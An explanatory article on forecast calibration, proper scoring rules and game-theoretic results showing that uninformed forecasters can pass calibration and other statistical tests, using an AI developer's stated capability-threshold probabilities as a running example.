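# Can uninformed forecasters pass calibration and scoring tests, and how can verifiers audit stated probabilities?

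## What does it mean for a forecaster to be calibrated?

A probability forecast is a number given in advance for how likely an event is, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance of a recession this year. A single forecast is almost impossible to refute, since a 30% chance of rain is compatible with both rain and no rain, so people who judge forecasters look at long runs of forecasts. They usually check calibration first. A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. Meteorologists and statisticians developed most of the tools for checking this between 1950 and the 1980s. Economists and game theorists later asked whether someone who knows nothing about the weather could pass the same tests.

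The question also matters outside meteorology. Suppose an AI developer publishes ten capability thresholds each quarter and states the probability that its next model will cross each one. One threshold might be breaking into a defended computer network without human help. Once the model exists, tests determine which thresholds it has crossed. A verifier, meaning a party independent of the developer, sees the probabilities before the outcomes and has to decide how much to trust the probabilities.

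### Measuring calibration

To turn the definition into a measurement, the verifier sorts the occasions into bins, one for each probability the forecaster used. On each occasion it takes the gap between the stated probability and the frequency of the event in that bin, and squares it. The average of those squares is the calibration error, which Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, write as

K = (1/t) Σ (cₛ − ā(cₛ))²

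where t is the number of occasions, cₛ is the forecast on occasion s, and ā(cₛ) is how often the event happened across all the occasions with that same forecast. Perfect calibration means K = 0. A forecaster who uses many different numbers will leave most bins with a single entry, so testers usually group neighbouring probabilities together. The economist Luciano Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, a set of lecture slides, cuts the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals and asks that the long-run frequency in each one lie within half an interval's width of the midpoint.

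A forecaster needs very little knowledge to meet this standard. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) calls this forecaster "well-calibrated but clearly useless" to anyone who already knows the base rate. Meteorologists use such "climatological" forecasts as a reference point. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) notes that they are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, which is the concentration of a forecast on particular outcomes.

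The forecaster does not even need to know the base rate at the start. A. P. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) considers a forecaster who has seen r rainy days out of n and gives a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) for rain the next day. If the frequency of rain settles to any limit, these forecasts end up calibrated. The AI developer could do much the same by calculating the share of past thresholds its models crossed and giving that share as the probability for every item on the new list.

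### Scoring rules

A scoring rule grades each forecast against what happened. The best known is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where a standing complaint was that verification formulas gave forecasters an incentive for "playing the system". In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he sought a formula that gave them no reason to state anything except what they thought.

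Some scoring rules reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than the square of that difference. A forecaster who believes the chance of an event is 30% and states q expects a penalty of 0.3(1 − q) + 0.7q, which equals 0.3 + 0.4q. This is smallest at q = 0, so the forecaster does best by calling the event impossible. Under this rule, a developer minimizing its expected penalty would report a probability of zero for every danger it considered less than 50% likely.

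Squaring removes the problem. Let p be what the forecaster believes and q what it states. Its expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p. Any misstatement, up or down, therefore makes the expected score worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule proper if stating one's belief gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if nothing else does equally well. This rule is strictly proper. They credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the idea, in 1956.

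The other common strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is −log q if the event happens and −log(1 − q) if it does not. It differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the logarithmic penalty (with natural logarithms) is 4.6. If the forecast was 0.01%, the Brier penalty rises only to 0.9998, while the logarithmic penalty doubles to 9.2. For a forecast of exactly zero, the logarithmic penalty is infinite. Lower scores are better here, though some authors, including Gneiting and Raftery, flip the signs and treat scores as rewards.

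A proper scoring rule guarantees an incentive to report honestly only if the forecaster cares solely about its expected score. DeGroot and Fienberg saw little reason to believe that real forecasters do, and a developer with a product to release may care much more about how regulators interpret its stated probabilities. Propriety also concerns only incentives, so it doesn't establish whether a good score reflects any knowledge.

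### Splitting the Brier score

Suppose the new model crosses three of the ten thresholds. One forecaster had given all ten a 30% chance of being crossed. Another had given 75% to four of them, including the three that were crossed, and 0% to the other six. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second had narrowed the crossings down to four thresholds.

The Brier score registers the difference because it is the sum of two parts. Within any bin, the average squared distance between the outcomes and the stated probability equals the variance of the outcomes around their own average, plus the squared gap between that average and the stated probability. Averaging the gaps over all the bins gives the calibration error K. Averaging the variances gives the refinement R, which is low when the forecaster's different probabilities separate the occasions where the event is common from those where it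 is rare. So

Brier score = K + R.

A bin in which the event happens with frequency f has variance f(1 − f). The first forecaster has one bin, with variance 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The second forecaster's 75% bin holds 40% of the events and has variance 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The 0% bin has zero variance, so R = 0.4 × 0.1875 = 0.075. The table also includes a third forecaster, who sorted the thresholds exactly as the second did but said 90% and 10%.

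| Forecasts | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 75% for four, 0% for six | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 90% for four, 10% for six | 0.015 | 0.075 | 0.09 |

A verifier who looked only at calibration would rank the third forecaster last, although its forecasts are far more useful than a constant forecast of 30%. Its miscalibration is easy to correct in hindsight by reading "90%" as 75% and "10%" as 0%. Foster and Hart show that refinement equals the Brier score that remains after the best possible relabelling of this kind. Relabelling would not help the first forecaster, because it uses only one label.

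With only ten events, the second forecaster's result is decent evidence of knowledge but falls short of proof, because someone choosing four of the ten thresholds at random would catch all three crossings one time in thirty. Brier's original paper includes a real case with the same base rate, in which it rained on three of ten forecast occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so in modern units the scores are about 0.095 and 0.21.

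The split also holds for scoring rules other than squared error. DeGroot and Fienberg proved a version of it for strictly proper rules in general, and *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2025) gives the corresponding formula for every proper rule. Different rules can disagree about which of two calibrated forecasters is more refined, unless one forecaster's numbers contain all the information in the other's. That is the case when someone who heard only the more informative forecasts could blur them at random to produce forecasts like the other forecaster's. The 75%-and-0% forecaster is more refined than the 30% forecaster in this sense, since anyone can ignore the first one's forecasts and always say 30%. By the same ordering, the constant forecaster is the least refined of all calibrated forecasters, and the most refined is the one who says only 0% or 100% and is always right.

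Many weather and climate papers divide the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty, as *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* describes. Reliability is the calibration error. Uncertainty is the variance at the base rate (0.21 here), and resolution is the amount by which sorting reduces it (0.135 for the second forecaster). Refinement is uncertainty minus resolution.

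In practice, too, forecasts with similar calibration can differ greatly in sorting. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) compares two surveys of expected US inflation, one of professional forecasters and one of randomly sampled consumers. Their calibration was broadly similar, but the data could not rule out that the consumers' forecasts completely failed to distinguish high-inflation periods from low ones. A check of calibration alone would have missed this contrast. However, these are forecasts of a quantity, not a probability, and a failure to detect sorting does not prove there was none.

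### Dawid's theorem

Forecasters tend to think they are calibrated, and Dawid proved that a forecaster with coherent beliefs must expect to be calibrated in the long run. Each evening, his forecaster knows everything that has happened so far and computes the probability of rain tomorrow from Π, a single probability distribution over everything that might ever be observed. Someone then selects days for a test, using any method that decides whether to include a day based only on what was known the evening before. Among the selected days up to day k, let pₖ be the fraction on which it rained and πₖ the average forecast. Dawid's theorem is that if the selection never stops, pₖ − πₖ goes to zero with probability one according to Π.

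Selecting the days on which the forecast was close to 30% gives calibration in the ordinary sense. The proof relies on the forecaster expecting each day's error (outcome minus forecast) to average zero, given everything known beforehand. A rule that uses only past information therefore can't pick out days on which the forecaster expects to err in a particular direction, and over a long enough run the average error approaches zero.

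Choosing which days to check also lets a tester run a stronger test than the ordinary one. Dawid's base-rate learner, which forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2), appears calibrated over the whole sequence. But if rain comes in spells, it will rain more often than forecast on days that follow a rainy day, and a tester who selects only those days will detect the error. A verifier could likewise compare forecasts with frequencies for just the thresholds concerned with hacking, for example.

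The theorem guarantees calibration only "according to Π", the forecaster's own beliefs. In a comment printed with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane imagined a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one. These beliefs are coherent, and the person confidently expects to be calibrated until an odd-numbered day turns out to be dry. So a developer's sincere statement that it expects its probabilities to be well calibrated is no evidence that they will be, because any coherent forecaster in Dawid's setting expects this, whatever it believes. Dawid himself found the result troubling. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet a coherent one must give its own long-run miscalibration a probability of zero, and it cannot correct itself in response to a bad record without becoming incoherent.

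The theorem has two further limits. First, it concerns an endless sequence, and as Kadane pointed out, no finite run of outcomes settles what happens in the limit. Ten thresholds a quarter give forty outcomes a year. Second, it assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) found that without such feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if it regards them as independent. The developer states all ten probabilities at once. Suppose it gives 30% for each because it thinks the model will cross every threshold if training produces one breakthrough, and none otherwise. It then expects either ten crossings or zero, not the three that would match its forecasts. The developer does get feedback between lists, so it should expect the frequencies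 to match its stated probabilities over very many quarters, but they need not match within a single list.

### Informed and uninformed forecasters

Now suppose that Π is correct, so that the forecaster's beliefs match the process that produces the outcomes. The "probability one" in the theorem is then a real probability, and the forecaster will pass the calibration test in the long run. Pomatto points out that a tester with no theory of the weather can therefore use calibration without risk of failing a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

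In what follows, an informed forecaster is one who knows the probabilities that govern the outcomes or has real evidence about them. An uninformed forecaster knows the test and any past outcomes that somebody reveals, but nothing else about what governs the outcomes. The theoretical literature draws a sharper line. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), the informed expert derives its predictions from the true process, and the uninformed one "concocts predictions strategically to pass the test". Most developers will fall between the two, with good evidence about some thresholds and almost none about others.

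A test can go wrong by failing an informed forecaster, which statisticians call a type I error, or by passing an uninformed one. In the running example, the first error discredits a developer whose numbers were sound, and the second leads a verifier to approve numbers that were not based on any knowledge. It is easy to avoid only one of these errors. For example, a test that everybody passes never fails an informed forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, therefore want a test to guard against both. They call a test manipulable if a forecaster with no knowledge can randomize its forecasts so that it will probably pass whatever happens.

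Dawid's theorem protects only against the first mistake, failing an informed forecaster. The base-rate forecaster shows how easily the second, passing an uninformed one, can occur when frequencies are steady. It can also occur when they are unsteady, as a verifier might expect in AI development, where new training methods and thresholds arrive every few months. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys results in which an agent who knows only the test can pass it, and for calibration there is a randomised strategy that works on every possible sequence of outcomes.

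## How can a forecaster who knows nothing pass a calibration test?

The forecaster chooses its forecasts partly at random and uses new ones to make up for errors in the old ones. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that this strategy passes the test even when an opponent picks the outcomes to spoil the forecasts. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the first technical report.

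Most of this literature measures calibration error as the average gap between stated probabilities and frequencies, without squaring the gaps. An error of 10% therefore means that forecasts and frequencies differ by ten percentage points on average. If either the squared or the unsquared error approaches zero, so does the other.

### Why a fixed rule fails

Suppose a forecaster computes each day's probability from past outcomes by a fixed rule with no randomness. Anyone who knows the rule can work out the forecast before the outcome is settled. David Oakes and A. P. Dawid showed in 1985 that such a forecaster is easy to defeat. Suppose the event happens on exactly those days when the forecast is below 50%. It then happens every time the forecast is 20% and never when the forecast is 70%, so every probability the forecaster uses is wrong by at least 50 percentage points, whatever the rule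 and however long the sequence.

Dawid's earlier theorem still holds, because a coherent forecaster gives this particular sequence a probability of zero.

Game theorists describe the situation as a game between the forecaster and an opponent, "nature", who chooses the outcomes. They assume an opponent because a strategy that succeeds against the worst possible one will succeed on any sequence of outcomes, including those that nobody chose to defeat the forecaster, such as the weather or the results of capability tests.

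### Hiding the draw

The forecaster can instead toss a coin each day, saying 49% on heads and 51% on tails. Nature may know this plan, and it sees all past forecasts and outcomes, but it has to settle today's outcome without seeing today's coin. To repeat the trick above, nature would have to make the event happen after 49% and not after 51%, which it can't do without knowing how the coin landed. In the long run, the event will be about equally common after both forecasts.

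If Nature instead made the event happen every day, both forecasts would be far too low, but the forecaster would see the errors build up and move to higher numbers.

Foster and Vohra proved that for any tolerance, however small, the forecaster has a randomised strategy whose calibration error ends up within that tolerance on every sequence of outcomes, with probability one. This probability concerns only the forecaster's own random draws, unlike the probability in Dawid's theorem, which concerns the forecaster's beliefs about the weather.

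### Hart's minimax proof

The game theorist Sergiu Hart found a short proof in 1995, during a lecture by Foster. It first restricts the forecaster to a grid of N evenly spaced probabilities and fixes the number of rounds, T, in advance. If N is 10, the grid is 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%.

Each player now has a finite number of complete plans, where a plan specifies what to do after every possible history. So forecasting is now a finite game, in which calibration error is the forecaster's loss and nature's gain. Both players may choose their plans at random.

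Next, suppose the forecaster knew nature's strategy, including the probabilities nature uses when it randomises. Each day it could work out the true probability of the event and state the nearest grid point. Its forecasts would still differ from the frequencies for two reasons:

- **Rounding.** This moves each forecast by at most 1/(2N).
- **Luck.** Over n days with the same forecast, the number of events typically strays from its expected value by at most ½√n. The total is largest when the forecaster uses all N grid points equally often, T/N times each. It then comes to N × ½√(T/N) = ½√(NT), which is ½√(N/T) per round.

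If T = N³, the second part also equals 1/(2N), so the expected calibration error is at most 1/N.

So far the forecaster has needed to know what nature is doing. The last step removes that requirement using John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, which applies to finite games in which players can randomise. Under the theorem, if a player has a reply to each of the opponent's possible strategies that achieves a certain result, then the player also has a single strategy that achieves this result against all of them.

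Matching pennies is a simple example. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match. If the first player knew the second's probabilities, they could win at least half the time by showing the more likely side. The theorem implies that a single strategy wins at least half the time against every opponent, and tossing the coin is such a strategy.

In the forecasting game, a forecaster that knows nature's strategy can keep its expected error at or below 1/N. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster therefore has one randomised strategy that achieves the same bound whatever strategy nature uses. With ten grid points, this guarantees an expected error of at most 10% after 1,000 rounds. The proof shows that this strategy exists but not how to construct it.

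### A rule that works by hand

Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, supplies a recipe. The smallest version, which appears in Pomatto's slides, allows only two forecasts, 25% and 75%. The 25% forecast passes if the event happens at most half the time after it, and the 75% forecast passes if the event happens at least half the time after it. The forecaster keeps two tallies:

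- The *excess* is the number of events after 25% forecasts, minus half the number of those forecasts.
- The *deficit* is half the number of 75% forecasts, minus the number of events after them.

A positive tally means the corresponding forecast is failing. If the deficit is zero or negative, the forecaster says 75%. If only the deficit is positive, it says 25%. If both tallies are positive, it says 25% with probability deficit/(excess + deficit) and 75% the rest of the time, so it favours the forecast with the smaller error.

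Here are eight rounds against a hostile opponent, Nature. Nature knows how likely the forecaster is to choose each forecast but can't see which one is drawn. It therefore applies the 1985 trick to the average forecast, making the event happen whenever that average is below 50%.

| Round | Chance of saying 25% | Event? | Forecast drawn | Excess afterwards | Deficit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
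| 1 | 0 | No | 75% | 0 | ½ |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | 25% | ½ | ½ |
| 3 | ½ | No | 25% | 0 | ½ |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | 25% | ½ | ½ |
| 5 | ½ | No | 75% | ½ | 1 |
| 6 | ⅔ | Yes | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | ½ | No | 25% | ½ | 1 |
| 8 | ⅔ | Yes | 75% | ½ | ½ |

In round 6, for example, the excess is ½ and the deficit is 1, so the forecaster says 25% with probability 1/(½ + 1) = ⅔. Its average forecast is about 42%, and nature produces the event. The forecaster draws 25%, so the excess rises to 1. In round 8 the probabilities are the same and nature again produces the event, but the forecaster draws 75%, so the deficit falls.

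After eight rounds with somewhat lucky draws, the tallies add up to 1. If nature had seen every draw, it could have raised one of the tallies by ½ each round, for a total of 4. The forecasts are still badly calibrated, since the event happened after three of the five 25% forecasts but only one of the three 75% forecasts.

The rule succeeds in the long run because of how it sets the odds. Call the excess e and the deficit d, and suppose both are positive. If the event happens, e rises by ½ with probability d/(e + d), and d falls by ½ with probability e/(e + d). Weighting each change by the size of its tally gives

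½ · ed/(e + d) − ½ · de/(e + d) = 0.

If the event does not happen, the signs reverse and the total is again zero. In both cases, the expected harm to one tally cancels the expected repair to the other, so e² + d² (counting negative tallies as zero) grows by at most ¼ per round on average. After T rounds, the expected sum of the positive tallies is at most √(T/2). As a share of T, this bound falls from 25% after eight rounds to about 2% after 1,000. David Blackwell's 1956 approachability theorem covers the general problem of keeping several running averages under control at once.

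This two-point grid gives only very coarse calibration, but the rule works on grids of any fineness. If the event's past frequency when some forecast was used lies within that forecast's interval, the forecaster uses that forecast again. Otherwise every forecast is either too low or too high. The lowest can only be too low and the highest can only be too high, so somewhere on the grid a forecast that is too low must sit directly below one that is too high. The forecaster randomises between those two. Carvajal (2009), in *Statistical Calibration*, corrected a slip in the original paper's choice of neighbours. Foster observes that, because the two forecasts are so close, the randomisation "only hides the last digit of the forecast".

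The rule does not involve predicting what will happen next. It works entirely by improving the past record, so Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, suggest calling it "backcasting" instead of forecasting. They also give an even simpler rule, which works directly with the gap between forecast and frequency at each grid point and reduces the long-run error to half the grid spacing, the lowest error any method can guarantee on that grid.

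### How fast the error shrinks

Researchers usually report total error, the average error multiplied by the number of rounds, T. An average error of 1/N after N³ rounds corresponds to a total error that grows like T^(2/3). Nobody improved on this exponent for more than two decades.

There are also limits on what any forecaster can achieve. If the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin, luck alone produces a total error of order T^0.5. Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, proved that outcomes can be chosen to make any forecaster's error grow faster, at a rate of T^0.528. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, raised this to T^0.54389, even when the outcomes are chosen without regard to the forecasts. They also found the first forecaster to beat the old rate of T^⅔, with an exponent slightly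 below ⅔ that they did not calculate.

Both lines of work rely on a board game played on a row of cells. One player points to an empty cell, and the other puts a plus or minus sign in it and may erase some earlier signs. Each sign stands for an uncorrected error at one forecast value. Nature can force a large calibration error if the first player can keep many signs on the board, and a forecaster can guarantee a small error if the second player can keep the number low.

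*Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) turned the existence proof into an algorithm with a manageable running time. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit exponent below ⅔, about 0.6629.

The lower exponent makes little practical difference. Over 1,000 rounds, it reduces the bound by less than 3%, ignoring constant factors. To halve its average error at this rate, a forecaster needs nearly eight times as many rounds. A method that matched the lower bound would need about four and a half times as many.

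Hart's analysis suggests that if a tester used this slowness to screen out uninformed forecasters, by setting a tolerance too strict for them to meet in the time available, informed forecasters would start to fail as well. Even a forecaster who knows each day's true probability and rounds it to a grid of N points needs on the order of N³ rounds to get the error down to 1/N, if those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

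### Calibration without randomising

The 1985 trick depends on treating forecasts just below 50% as separate from forecasts just above it. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) considers a more forgiving measure, smooth calibration, which pools nearby forecasts and gives them less weight the further apart they are. Suppose a forecaster says 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 29.99% on another 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. The forecaster is badly calibrated by the ordinary definition. But all 300 forecasts are close to 30%, and it rained on 90 of those days, so the forecaster is smoothly calibrated.

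A forecaster can provably guarantee smooth calibration without randomising. Against an opponent who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, the forecaster can alternate between 50.01% and 49.99%. Rain then falls every other day, while the forecasts stay close to 50%. The guarantee holds against every opponent, including one who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. This matters for published forecasts, because people who influence the outcome can read them before acting.

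Smooth calibration is also faster to achieve. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) shows that the best guaranteed total error over T forecasts grows like √T. It also cites an explicit deterministic method that keeps the calibration distance, the total amount by which the forecasts would have to move to be perfectly calibrated, to at most 2√T + 1. Over 1,000 forecasts, that is an average of at most about 6 percentage points per forecast. Over 40 forecasts, the limit is about 34 points per forecast, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful.

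An uninformed forecaster may therefore not need to randomise if the tester reads a calibration chart by eye and treats 49% and 51% as roughly the same forecast.

### What the strategy needs

These strategies work only if there are many rounds, the forecaster learns the outcomes between forecasts, and the forecaster knows the test. The developer who states ten probabilities each quarter clearly knows the test, but may not meet the other two conditions.

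At forty forecasts a year, the developer would need 25 years to reach the 1,000 rounds that guarantee an error of at most 10%. After one year, Hart's calculation guarantees only that the expected error is at most about 28 percentage points, even with the best grid. A developer who issues only a few forecasts a year would need even longer to reach 1,000 rounds.

The developer also states all ten probabilities before learning any of the results, so it can't use the first outcome to adjust the second forecast. It could give the whole list a single probability and treat each quarter as one round, but at four rounds a year, the 10% guarantee would take 250 years.

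Knowing the test is much easier, because calibration is an obvious thing to check and verifiers often publish their criteria. A developer that knows the verifier plans to check the hacking thresholds separately can keep separate tallies for them, although each tally will grow more slowly.

So the Foster–Vohra strategy is not much of a threat in a record this short. But the developer doesn't need it, because they can pass with a rough base rate, and often even with a wrong one. Suppose the developer says 30% for all ten thresholds, and that the model crosses each one independently. If 30% is correct, the number of crossings will be between one and six about 96% of the time, so a verifier who wants to avoid failing honest forecasters has to accept anything in that range. If the true probability is 50%, the developer will still pass about 83% of the time.

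The full strategy is more plausible where forecasts are frequent and quickly resolved. FiveThirtyEight, for instance, reported 107,962 forecasts of around 10% for sports and politics, and the predicted events happened 9% of the time. Foster and Hart mention this record in their 2021 paper, suggesting that good calibration is so easy to achieve with yes-or-no events that it shouldn't surprise anyone. They don't suggest that FiveThirtyEight's forecasters were consciously balancing their errors.

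### Bad news for testers, good news for users

Pomatto concludes that a calibration test can't tell an informed forecaster from an uninformed one who wants to pass. Over a long enough run both will almost certainly pass, so a pass gives little reason to favour one possibility over the other. It does count against some other possibilities, such as a sincere forecaster who is overconfident and doesn't try to correct for it. How much a tester should learn from a good record therefore depends on whether the forecaster had the motive and the feedback to produce one without being informed.

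Foster and Hart (2021) emphasise the benefits of calibration. They imagine a traveller who hears a rain forecast in an unfamiliar city. If the forecasts there are calibrated, the traveller can apply the same rule as at home, such as taking an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 70%. Otherwise, the traveller first has to find out what the local forecasters mean by "70%".

The same problem arises inside companies. A large online retailer had used an uncalibrated sales model for years, and its ordering team had learned to buy more stock than the model predicted. When the retailer switched to a more accurate, calibrated model, it lost money until the team stopped ordering extra. If the original model had been calibrated, the forecasting and ordering teams could have worked separately. The theorem shows that forecasters can provide calibration without assuming anything about how the world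 behaves.

The same mathematics can adjust the probabilities of a forecaster that has real knowledge. Such a forecaster should not switch to Foster's rule itself, because the rule ignores everything except the record of past errors. Okoroafor, Sun and Kleinberg, in *Faster Recalibration of an Online Predictor via Approachability*, use Blackwell's theorem to make a model's predictions calibrated while giving up little of their accuracy. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) shows that reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ rounds, the same as in Hart's proof, and that no method that preserves the accuracy of the original predictions can do substantially better.

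Any forecaster can therefore correct poor calibration, given enough rounds and prompt feedback. A tester can reasonably fault a forecaster who has had both and is still poorly calibrated, even though good calibration would have earned that forecaster little credit.

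## Which tests can an uninformed forecaster not pass?

Replacing a calibration test with a harder test is not enough to screen out uninformed forecasters. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that an uninformed forecaster who knows the test can pass it if the test uses only forecasts and outcomes and reliably passes informed forecasters.

A verifier can get around the theorem in several ways, each with a drawback. The verifier can ask for far more than a forecast, let some informed forecasters fail, make an assumption about how outcomes arise, or bring in a second forecaster.

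### Sandroni's theorem

A test is any rule that takes the list of forecasts and outcomes and returns "pass" or "fail". It might check calibration, the Brier score, the length of rainy spells, or all of them together. A test is fair if a forecaster who states the true probabilities passes with high probability, say 95%, whatever those probabilities are. Sandroni proved that for every fair test, some randomised way of forecasting passes with about the same probability on every possible sequence of outcomes.

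Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, start with an easy case, a test that only compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster says 50% on the first day, then 100% whenever its forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals always differ by exactly ½. After 40 days the average forecast is 1.25 percentage points away from the frequency of rain, even if every forecast since the first day was completely wrong.

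These forecasts would fail a calibration test, but the forecaster can pass it with a different strategy. The general argument is Hart's minimax proof, except that the forecaster aims to pass the test rather than to keep calibration error small. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities could state them and would pass 95% of the time, because the test is fair. Since the test is fair to informed forecasters in this way, the minimax theorem guarantees a single randomised strategy that does about as well without that knowledge.

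Ten yes-or-no outcomes can form 1,024 different sequences. A forecaster who says 50% every time treats them all as equally likely, so a fair test can fail that forecaster on at most 51 of them. Always saying 50% is still risky, because the actual sequence might be one of those 51. But every other plan also has a limited set of sequences on which it fails, and these sets differ from plan to plan. The forecaster can therefore choose a plan at random, with probabilities set so that it has at most about a 5% chance of failing on any sequence. The theorem guarantees that such probabilities exist for any fair test the verifier chooses.

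### Adding more checks

Dawid's base-rate learner fails when a tester looks only at days that follow a rainy day, but other uninformed forecasters can pass many checks of this kind at once. Lehrer's *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (2001) considers checks that use past outcomes to choose which days to examine and which event to examine on each. For any countable list of these checks, it constructs a forecasting scheme that passes them all on every sequence of outcomes. The scheme uses Blackwell's approachability method, keeping a running error for each check and picking forecasts that push the weighted errors back towards zero. The list can include every check that a computer could carry out, although no computer could then produce the forecasts.

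Lehrer's forecaster doesn't need to randomise, because his checks select days without using the forecasts. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra let the selection also depend on the current forecast, as it does in ordinary calibration, and some of those checks do require randomised forecasts. In *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (2005), Vovk and Shafer also let the selection depend on all earlier forecasts. Their result covers statistical tests unrelated to calibration too, such as whether the forecaster's errors shrink at the rate that chance would produce.

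Vovk and Shafer's proof also makes the forecaster's job look much easier. It treats a test as a strategy for betting against the forecasts. Each day, the forecaster only has to work out how that strategy would respond to each possible forecast and then solve a small one-day game, so it never needs a plan for the whole sequence.

### What the theorem needs

Tests that use only the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes that followed are called prequential. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that an uninformed forecaster can also pass every fair test in a wider class, called future-independent tests. In these tests, the forecaster hands over a complete theory at the start, giving a probability for the next outcome after every possible history. The verifier then knows, for example, what the forecaster would have said today if yesterday had been dry. When deciding whether to reject the theory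 today, the verifier may use all of this except what the theory implies about later days. Committing to a theory in advance doesn't stop an uninformed forecaster from passing, because it can choose the theory itself at random.

Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, extended the result to tests that use the entire infinite record. His theorem covers every test that is a Borel function, which includes any test a statistician is likely to write down. It also holds when the test requires forecasts several days ahead. The exceptions he found either rely on the axiom of choice or require forecasts of events that no finite record can settle, such as whether it will rain infinitely often.

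The forecaster also has to know the test, which gives the verifier some protection. The verifier gains nothing by announcing that it will choose one of five checks by lot, because the forecaster only needs to know the odds. But Olszewski and Sandroni show that no strategy passes all fair tests at once, so a forecaster who can't guess the odds can fail. A verifier who keeps its test secret must later show that it did not pick the test to get the verdict it wanted. It could do so by depositing the test with a third party before the outcomes arrive.

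### Asking for the whole theory

A verifier can screen out uninformed forecasters if the test may use a forecaster's entire theory, including its predictions for days that have not happened yet. With 40 outcomes arriving one after another, a complete theory contains about 1.1 trillion probabilities, so in practice the forecaster would have to hand over a formula or a program.

Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of an Expert*, ask the forecaster to name a very small set of infinite sequences that is certain to contain the real one. A forecaster whose theory is that each day has an independent two-thirds chance of rain can name the sequences in which the frequency of rain settles at two-thirds. If the theory is right, the real sequence belongs to that set with probability one.

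A set of sequences is "small", or "first category", if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. A set is nowhere dense if, whatever has happened so far, some further run of outcomes would rule out the whole set. For example, the set of sequences in which the frequency of rain stays within one percentage point of two-thirds from day 1,000 onwards is nowhere dense, because a long enough dry spell always breaks that pattern. Dekel and Feinberg proved that whichever small set the forecaster names, only a small set of processes gives it any chance of containing the real sequence. A guess will therefore fail under most processes, where "most" means all but a small set.

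But this does not yet rule out random guessing. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, showed that the calibration test has a similar property, since any fixed theory is calibrated only on a small set of sequences. Yet a forecaster who draws its theory at random can pass on all of them. Dekel and Feinberg later found a test that defeats random draws as well, but their proof assumed the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni removed that assumption with their global category test, which they could also write down explicitly. It works as follows:

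1. The verifier fixes a numbered list of sequences such that every possible finite record is the beginning of at least one of them. All the sequences in which it eventually stops raining for good would do.
2. For the i-th sequence on the list, the verifier uses the forecaster's theory to find how long the weather would have to match that sequence before the theory gave a probability of at most 1/2^(k+i) to its matching for that long and departing later. Here k is a level of strictness.
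3. The verifier flags the real record at level k if it matches any listed sequence for that long.
4. The theory fails if the real record gets a flag at every level k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and is not itself on the list.

Under the theory, the probability of a flag at level k is at most the sum of 1/2^(k+i) over the whole list, which is 1/2^k. The probability of a flag at every level is therefore zero, so an informed forecaster passes with probability one. An uninformed forecaster cannot guarantee a pass by randomising. If the weather matches a listed sequence for long enough, it triggers the flag for nearly every theory the forecaster might have drawn. Every finite record is the start of a listed sequence, so such a match can follow any record. Some sequences therefore make the forecaster certain to fail.

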